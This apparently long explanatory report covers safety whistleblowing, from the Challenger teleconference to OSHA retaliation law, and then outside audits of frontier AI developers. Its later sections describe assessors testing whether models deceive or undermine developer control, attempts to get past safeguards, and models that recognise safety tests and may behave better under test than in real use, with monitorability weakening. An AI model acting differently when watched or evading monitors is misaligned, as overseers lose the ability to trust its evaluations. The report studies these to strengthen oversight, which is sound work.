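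NASA's managers disagreed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. None of those launches had been as cold as this one would be. Someone pointed out that soot had got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot on the cold flight. When others asked him to quantify the danger, he couldn't, although he and a colleague had been trying to get the necessary data since October.

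George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by holding its position.

Instead, Thiokol's managers asked for a break. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. After about half an hour, Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

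Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the booster would fail. This change in the burden of proof decided the outcome because there was little evidence either way. Thiokol had no data below 53°F, which under the usual rule would have been a reason to wait.

The engineers had no way to reach the officials responsible for the launch. Their objection had to pass from Thiokol's managers to Mulloy, from Mulloy to his superior, Stanley Reinartz, and from Reinartz to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Reinartz testified that he decided not to pass it on. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11.30 that night, but only about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his own level.

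The commission concluded that the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. This is plausible even allowing for hindsight, because they had already postponed it the day before due to high winds.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had also argued for a delay. According to the Online Ethics Center, he alerted the commission to the teleconference. By then, the information could help only future crews. A confidential report would not have saved this crew, because the launch was about twelve hours away. The engineers needed Aldrich's telephone number and a rule that let anyone with an unresolved safety objection call him.

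### NASA's confidential reporting system

Some dangers cause near misses for weeks or years before they kill anyone, which leaves time to report them through a slower route. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

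The FAA created a reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its power to punish would make people reluctant to trust the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). NASA, which has no such power over pilots, has run the system since April 1976 with FAA funding.

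The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how people report aviation incidents to NASA. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the incident on a form, which includes a strip with their name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report involves a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporters' names still attached.

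With any other report, an analyst can contact the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It also deletes any details that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. The FAA says that confidentiality has never been broken under NASA's management.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA cannot use the report itself to punish a pilot, but it may learn of the same violation from another source. In that case it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

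- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. The exchange is sensible because the FAA gives up a penalty for an honest mistake and learns about a hazard it might never have discovered. It works less well for deliberate wrongdoing. A mechanic who reports a forged maintenance record, for example, may be reporting a crime, in which case NASA would pass on the mechanic's name.

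NASA generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. When a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it, and it has sent more than 8,150 of these alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. More than half of that month's reports came from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics, so NASA probably learns more about flying than about maintenance.

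Reports to NASA contributed to a 1981 rule that bars pilots from unnecessary tasks and conversation at critical points in a flight, and to the development of collision-warning equipment. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the reports have prevented. The number of reports about a hazard is also a poor measure of how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report. NASA cannot require anyone to act on the alerts it issues.

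### Allegations at nuclear plants

Nuclear workers can report concerns directly to a regulator that can shut down a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such a report an allegation until the agency has established whether the report is true. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* records 261 allegations that year, many of them containing more than one concern. Over five years the agency confirmed about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about other nuclear materials. Unconfirmed concerns may still be true. One anonymous report from the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, for example, was too vague to check.

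The NRC also uses the number of reports to find plants where people are afraid to raise concerns. Workers who trust their managers will usually tell them first, so a sudden rise in reports to the regulator can be a sign that they have lost that trust. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, reports from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median for an operating site was three. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through the chain of command. A separate team interviewed 12 people from other departments, who felt free to raise concerns, so a small survey of the whole plant could easily have missed the problem.

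A follow-up inspection in March 2025 found no new problems. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which counts reports from all outside sources, lists 21 for Saint Lucie in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The interviews in 2025 make it more likely that conditions had improved than that workers had given up on reporting.

The NRC is less good at resolving complaints of retaliation. By the end of April 2025 it had confirmed none of the complaints it received in 2024, although most of those that merited investigation were still open. About a quarter of the reactor complaints that passed its initial test had closed, and workers had withdrawn 83 per cent of those. The agency can punish the plant for retaliation, but a worker who wants their job back has to go to the Labor Department.

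Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small workplace. The NRC doesn't publish figures for most of its smaller licensees because an employer with few staff could more easily work out who had complained.

### Dissent inside the regulator

An NRC engineer who thinks the agency is making a mistake has no other nuclear regulator to report it to. The engineer can decline to endorse a document and record the reasons, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision the agency has already made. A panel of colleagues who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the engineer can appeal to a more senior manager.

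Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until there was proof that their equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected the argument in 2014, and the plant kept running.

The reviewers in such a case understand the subject, but they work for the agency whose decision they are judging. Staff who remain unconvinced can go to the agency's inspector general, Congress or the public. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens about an electrical weakness at nearly all US reactors. A plant worker with the same concern could have reported it to the NRC as an ordinary allegation.

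### What a worker has to prove

Congress has written protections against retaliation one industry at a time, so a worker's rights depend on who the employer is and what the report was about. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, enforces 25 of these laws. A claim generally has four parts:

- **Protected disclosure.** The worker made a report, or took some other step, that the law protects. Under the general workplace safety law, the National Law Review explains, the worker needs to have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the workplace was unsafe, but doesn't have to have been right. Reports to the employer count.
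- **Employer's knowledge.** The people who punished the worker knew about the report. Workers who reported anonymously may find this hard to prove.
- **Adverse action.** The employer dismissed or demoted the worker, or did some other harm.
- **Causal link.** The report was at least part of the reason.

Under many of these laws, the burden of proof shifts from the employee to the employer. Suppose an aircraft inspector reports cracked parts in March and is dismissed in April. The inspector must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if there were other reasons. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the inspector anyway. Its case would be stronger if managers had put the inspector on a redundancy list in February, and weaker if they had written the inspector's first bad appraisal the day after the report.

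The same test protects nuclear workers, seamen and people who report fraud at listed companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a fraud case that a worker does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

The general workplace safety law, which covers most private-sector employees, gives weaker protection. Workers have to show that the employer would not have acted against them without the report, and only the Labor Department can take the case to court. They also have only 30 days to complain, compared with 90 days under the aviation law and 180 days under the nuclear and maritime laws.

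Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes how OSHA handles a retaliation complaint in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. An investigator checks that the complaint meets the legal requirements, asks the employer for its side and lets the worker reply. The investigator may then interview witnesses and read documents, and OSHA sometimes tries mediation. OSHA then decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. As in Lochridge's case, nobody in this process has to inspect any cracked parts the worker has found, so the worker should also report them to the safety regulator.

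### How complaints end

OSHA publishes the outcomes under each law. The table adds up the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023.

| Law | Cases | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General workplace safety | 12,957 | 0.8% | 26.6% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| Aviation | 484 | 2.7% | 16.7% | 68.2% | 12.4% |
| Nuclear | 159 | 1.3% | 27.0% | 57.2% | 14.5% |
| Maritime (Seaman's Protection Act) | 61 | 3.3% | 16.4% | 60.7% | 19.7% |
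| All laws | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24.0% | 56.9% | 18.0% |

About a quarter of workers therefore got a finding in their favour or a settlement. It's hard to tell from these figures how many deserved one. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims before OSHA rules on them, which lowers the share it upholds, but they may also settle weak claims to save legal fees. OSHA may also have dismissed some claims because it investigated them poorly. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an official audit of cases from the year to October 2009, which found that about 80 per cent of investigations had missed at least one essential step. The audit is too old to be good evidence about OSHA's work today.

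The table also omits complaints that OSHA never opened as cases. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. If those cases end as earlier ones did, about 6 per cent of complainants will get a finding or a settlement, although many of the others had complained to the wrong agency.

The average open investigation was 151 days old in 2025, down from 187 the year before but still a long time for a worker to go without wages. Over two years the whistleblower staff had shrunk from 145 to 114, and the Labor Department proposed in its 2027 budget request to move 38 of those posts to a new Office of Civil Rights. That office would handle the other 24 laws, including those for aviation, nuclear power and shipping. OSHA expects the change to speed up its own cases. But the move would separate many retaliation investigators from OSHA, and the new office would have to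 take over OSHA's recent arrangements with the Coast Guard for sharing complaints from seamen.

Many workers who see wrongdoing don't report it. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey in which 45 per cent of US workers said they had seen wrongdoing. Of those, 65 per cent had reported it, and 22 per cent of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. Among those who stayed silent, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. At these rates, a workforce of 1,000 would include about 64 people who suffered retaliation for reporting and 72 who stayed silent at least partly out of fear of it. The survey relied on workers' own accounts and was not specifically about safety.

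### Who discovers corporate fraud

Researchers know more about whistleblowing on fraud than on engineering, because fraud cases leave court records and a known date of exposure. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one. According to a 2007 version of the study, employees exposed 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators 16 per cent, the media and auditors 14 per cent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 6 per cent.

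So employees found more frauds than the auditors whose job was to examine the accounts. The study may slightly undercount what auditors catch, because it covers only frauds that became public. If an auditor makes a company correct its figures before publishing them, the fraud may never become public.

According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), which quotes the same study, in 82 per cent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged being dismissed, forced to resign or given significantly different duties as a result. These employees exposed some of the largest frauds of the period, so the share is probably lower for someone who reports a small problem to a supervisor.

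Findings on internal reporting are more encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied how much employees at US public companies used internal hotlines, using records from a company that runs them for other businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over the next three years. A company with few internal reports may therefore have more hidden problems than one with many.

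However, the researchers could not assign hotlines or reports at random, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less legal trouble for other reasons. The result still weakens a manager's claim that a lack of complaints is a good sign.

### Paying for information

The United States also pays some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and, if the case succeeds, keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues studied the effect of these rewards by comparing health care with other industries. Health care companies sell a great deal to the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards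 may not explain the whole gap. The study found no sign that rewards had led to more frivolous suits, which is what critics of rewards usually fear.

The SEC runs a similar programme for financial violations, and Congress extended the idea to car safety in 2015. If the penalties exceed $1 million, someone who reports a serious defect can receive 10 to 30 per cent of them. In 2021 the US road safety agency paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai employee who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. A reward of that size can make up for a lost career, although the employee had to wait about five years for it.

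### From fraud to engineering

Employees discover fraud mainly because they are close to it, and the same should be equally true of cracked welds and skipped tests. Other findings about fraud apply less well to safety concerns. People who invent sales figures generally know they are lying, and an investigator can compare the figures with invoices. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, competent people disagreed about what the evidence meant. A general hotline run by lawyers may have nobody able to judge such a dispute.

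Rewards are also harder to design for safety reports than for fraud reports. Fraud programmes pay a share of the money recovered, but a warning that prevents an accident may lead to no penalty. If Boisjoly's warning had stopped the *Challenger* launch, there would have been no fine from which to pay him a reward. A reward based on penalties might also tempt an employee to wait while a small violation grows into a large one. The kind of immunity the FAA gives pilots suits early warnings better, because the reporter benefits before anyone has been hurt.

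Researchers would also struggle to repeat the fraud studies in engineering, because disasters are rare and a successful warning often leaves no accident to study.

### Mistaken and self-serving reports

Employers object that strong protection invites bad reports, because some workers will misunderstand what they have seen and others will report a danger to gain legal protection when they expect to be fired. Both happen, and checking these reports costs money. If each check costs $20,000 and one report in five is correct, which is close to the NRC's rate for reactor concerns, each confirmed problem costs $100,000 to find. That is a small expense for finding a failing pressure hull but a large one for finding a missing signature, so whoever receives the reports should use the severity of the harm described to decide how thoroughly to check each one.

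A report made from a bad motive can still be true. If a resentful employee says a weld has cracked, an inspector can look at the weld. Motive matters more when the only evidence is the employee's word, for example about what a manager said in a private meeting.

Employers have a stronger complaint about the burden of proof. If a poor performer has made a report, a company with untidy personnel records may struggle to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway, and may settle instead. But an employer can protect itself by writing down its reasons as problems arise, and most complaints to OSHA fail. The law also doesn't protect anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

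Protecting only people whose reports prove correct would remove some of these drawbacks, but it would also deter people from speaking up when a warning is most useful. Boisjoly could not prove on 27 January that the O-rings would fail. Under such a rule, he would have had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the law would protect him.

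## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

Roger Boisjoly could not prove that cold O-rings would fail, but everyone in the teleconference agreed on what an O-ring was supposed to do. People who assess frontier AI often lack that kind of agreement about what they are assessing. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data until it performs well, rather than designing it part by part, so outsiders have no drawing to check against a rule. Assessors have to learn about the model from its behaviour and from the records and staff of the company that trained it.

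Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, voluntarily agreed in late 2026 to let outside assessors work inside their companies. No certificate depends on the results of the assessments.

### What an assessor examines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended model behaviour, theft of the model or users' data, and wider social harm (such as addiction to AI).

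Testing the model is the most familiar part of outside assessment. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Assessors can also try to get past a developer's safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and a second program that blocks dangerous answers.

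Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its safeguards. Security assessors therefore ask who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice.

Developers also use new models internally before they release them, sometimes to help build the next one. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if the public never has access to it, so an assessor who tests only released products will miss some of the danger. The assessor also has to understand how the company makes decisions, including who can delay a release and whether the safety team finished its tests or a manager cut them short.

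An assessor who examines only one of these things may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest, just as a safety standard for a coffee pot's cord doesn't cover its heating element. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test is still dangerous if a criminal can steal it.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

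At AAL-1, the auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides, and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

An AAL-2 auditor sees more than an AAL-1 auditor, takes less on trust, and considers risks across the whole company. Suppose a developer says that it tests every model before giving staff access. An AAL-1 auditor might read the company's summary of the tests for one model. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the dates of all the tests with the dates when staff got access to each model, and ask staff whether the records are right. The paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

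AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to verify more and more claims directly and to look for subtle errors that take careful investigation to find. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and trials to change this. Deception is much harder to rule out than error, because a dishonest company could supply false records that all agree with each other. An auditor might have to account for all of the company's computing hardware to show that it had no secret model. The auditor would also need to confirm, without relying on the company's word, that the model tested was the one customers use. Some of the evidence is too sensitive for a developer to hand over. The paper suggests that AI tools could analyse it and give the auditor only the results,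 but the auditor would then have to trust the tools.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, and one works for UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's laboratory. Because they stand to gain if more companies buy audits, their admission that nobody can yet provide the two highest levels is more credible.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this access had begun for a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California that evaluates AI models.

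OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work under different terms, some more public than others.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people, with internal tools | Selected models, records and staff |
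| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Pay | None, but METR gets free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Delay | Published a November report within about two weeks of its last data | OpenAI can ask for time before publication |
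| Right to publish | METR publishes its conclusions, with no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce cannot report results on internal-only models |

Each of OpenAI's assessors has a different job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

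Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. If OpenAI controls the work, it would be a first-party check under ISO/IEC's definitions.

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this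 kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The limits on conversations with employees matter most. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It can use a remark as a lead, and it can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But an employee who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to volunteer information through a process that alerts the company.

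Transluce will send the safety committee of OpenAI's board an unredacted copy of its findings, which the public will not get, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. David Lochridge had no comparable body above Stockton Rush to appeal to. The committee does, however, still belong to OpenAI's own foundation.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger but also has weaknesses. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

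METR does not take payment for its assessments, so it has less financial reason to be lenient than a classification society has. But it needs Anthropic's permission to continue. A shipowner who loses class may also lose insurance and bank loans, whereas Anthropic would lose little except credibility if it ended METR's assessments. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

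### What assessors have published

Published reviews show that assessors are willing to criticise the companies that give them access. In a review from May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if that had been the only evidence, but its own tests and other information pointed to a low risk. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have missed the weak reasoning, and similar reasoning might have led to a wrong answer about the next model.

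METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Because METR examined all four companies in the same month, it could make comparisons that no single company could make alone.

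The most important test so far of how much an assessor can tell the public came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the acceleration.

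METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. That is a reasonable motive, since a safety review should not help others build dangerous technology faster. But outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of it could support more than one interpretation. METR was at least able to tell readers which important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

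The private version of Anthropic's August risk report shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public version was not false, but it expressed more certainty than the company had.

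METR and Anthropic also disagreed about what the figures meant, which is the kind of disagreement outside review is supposed to make public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Assessors have less evidence that their work changes the models. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. That is encouraging, but the public cannot tell how many problems the testers missed.

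### Management certificates and AIUC-1

AI companies can already get certificates, but for narrower claims. The 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under this standard.

Such a certificate can show a customer that a company has a system for managing risk and follows it, but not that a model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A company can follow a procedure that leaves out the most important danger. *Titan*'s last dive, for example, passed OceanGate's own risk assessment.

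AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to product certification. It applies to AI agents that businesses use, such as those that answer customers' questions, and includes tests of the agents themselves. The company also connects certification with insurance, as Hartford did for steam boilers.

But many such agents run on a frontier model from another company. The certifier can test how the agent handles a customer's private data without learning how the model's developer trained it or protects its weights. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

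### Changing models and missing standards

A classification society can survey a ship once a year because steel usually corrodes slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it and people find new uses for it.

Suppose a developer makes significant changes to a system at random times, on average once every four weeks. The chance that the system has not changed significantly $t$ weeks after an assessment is $e^{-t/4}$. That is 22 per cent after six weeks, the length of Transluce's pilot, and almost zero after a year. An annual certificate would therefore be out of date for most of the year.

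One proposal is to attach conditions to each audit finding and let the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors could review slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, at regular intervals and return early after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks could watch for smaller changes in between. Shipowners follow a simple version of this when they report damage to their classification society, as they are required to do, but an AI developer would have something to report much more often.

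AI models are easier to test than ships in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a test of one copy is informative about all of them. A submersible builder would need a new hull for each independent trial, but a tester can run the same model hundreds of times in an afternoon. The results still apply only to situations like those tested, and hundreds of millions of users will use the model in situations that no tester thought of.

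Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Class rules set the margin by which a submersible's hull must survive its proof test, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's ability to deceive people or help an attacker. The terms of the assessments are also unsettled. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

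Developers set most of the thresholds themselves. When METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed one, neither could appeal to an outside rule. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. The standard can help readers judge whether an assessor had enough access and freedom, but not whether the model is safe enough.

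### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A capable AI model may work out that a situation is artificial without being programmed to do so. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test.

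Alignment evaluations test whether a model does what its developers intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

This does not mean that the model cheated 96 per cent of the time. It may have behaved as it would have done anyway. A model that also suspects a test during ordinary work may behave well there for the same reason. The danger comes from a difference between the two. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and then at a constant rate. If it suspects a test in a share $r_t$ of tests and a share $r_u$ of real uses, then

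$$\frac{\text{misbehaviour in use}}{\text{misbehaviour in tests}} = \frac{1-r_u}{1-r_t}$$

If the shares are 96 per cent in tests and 50 per cent in use, the model misbehaves 12.5 times as often in use. Normally, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Here they would show only that the rate in use was below about one in 800. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests could show that the rate in use was low.

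Looking at real use can help, whereas running more tests does not. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Apollo Research plans to look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use, and METR will examine records from training. Both can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may show that it suspected a test or planned something its developers would not want.

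That evidence may be getting less reliable. UK AISI found that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). An assessor should therefore treat written reasoning that reveals bad behaviour as useful evidence of it, but treat reasoning that reveals none as weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

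### What a certificate could say today

A truthful certificate for a frontier model would be long and would make only limited claims. It would identify the exact version of the model, the dates of the assessment, which records and employees the assessor could reach, what the company redacted, and who paid. It could then report findings, for example that testers made 3,000 attempts of a certain kind to get instructions for a cyberattack and that none succeeded. It would also report how often the model appeared to treat the situation as a possible test.

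Even the finding about cyberattacks would need a warning, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random. Those 3,000 failures would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. But an attacker may spend weeks looking for the one that works, and thousands of other people can then copy it.

The certificate would hold only within stated limits, as evidence from technology qualification does, and it should expire when the developer makes a significant change. A certificate for the company's security or decision-making could reasonably last longer, because those usually change more slowly than its models. An assessor could also certify that a developer had followed its published safety policy over a given period, but that certificate would be worth little if the policy were weak.

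Nobody could truthfully certify today that a frontier model is safe for every use, or that its developer has hidden nothing important. Certifying that the developer has hidden nothing important would require AAL-4.

### Whether audits are premature

Critics can use this to argue that audits have come too early. If assessors don't know what to measure, lawmakers and companies may adopt a poor standard that is hard to replace. A weak audit may also be worse than none if it persuades customers to trust a dangerous model. And if only the most careful developers agree to an audit, they will bear costs that their competitors avoid.

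These are good arguments against a simple pass-or-fail certificate. CDEI found that certification matured late in other industries, and the same will probably be true of AI. But the arguments are much weaker against letting outsiders examine the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey needed only someone with the skill to notice that the sample was too small and the freedom to say so, not an official standard for surveys. People also learn from such reviews what a standard should contain.

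Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma in which regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. Assessments that produce evidence without granting approval are a sensible way to reduce both risks. They can still create false confidence, especially if a company advertises its on-site assessors but says little about what they can see. Assessors can limit this risk by publishing their terms, as Transluce did before its pilot began. A legal duty to submit to audits would be the most direct way to stop careless developers from opting out.

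Waiting for mature standards would also take too long. The FAA needed more than five years to settle its criteria for Joby's air taxi. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier AI only if it is no more than a year behind the best, so a standard that took five years to write would be based on models that no longer counted as frontier AI.

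## Laws and proposals for certifying AI developers

A government that cannot write a detailed AI standard quickly enough could instead set the outcomes it wants and let private bodies work out the details. Several American proposals would do this through independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers against those outcomes. Rival proposals would have government staff or insurers do the checking. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

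### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this kind of system a "regulatory market". *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains that developers in such a market must pay private regulators for oversight, and that the government licenses these regulators and holds them accountable for safety. The regulators compete, so one that finds a better or cheaper way to reach the required outcome should win clients from the others.

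Licensing private regulators would work best for outcomes that a government can count. For lifts, it could compare how many people were hurt in those each regulator oversaw. But an AI catastrophe may be so rare that a careless regulator and a careful one both have perfect records for years. The government would then have to judge the regulators by their methods, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

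Hadfield's version is compulsory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary one, in which a developer can have a government-authorised private body certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models, but would still have to obey other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

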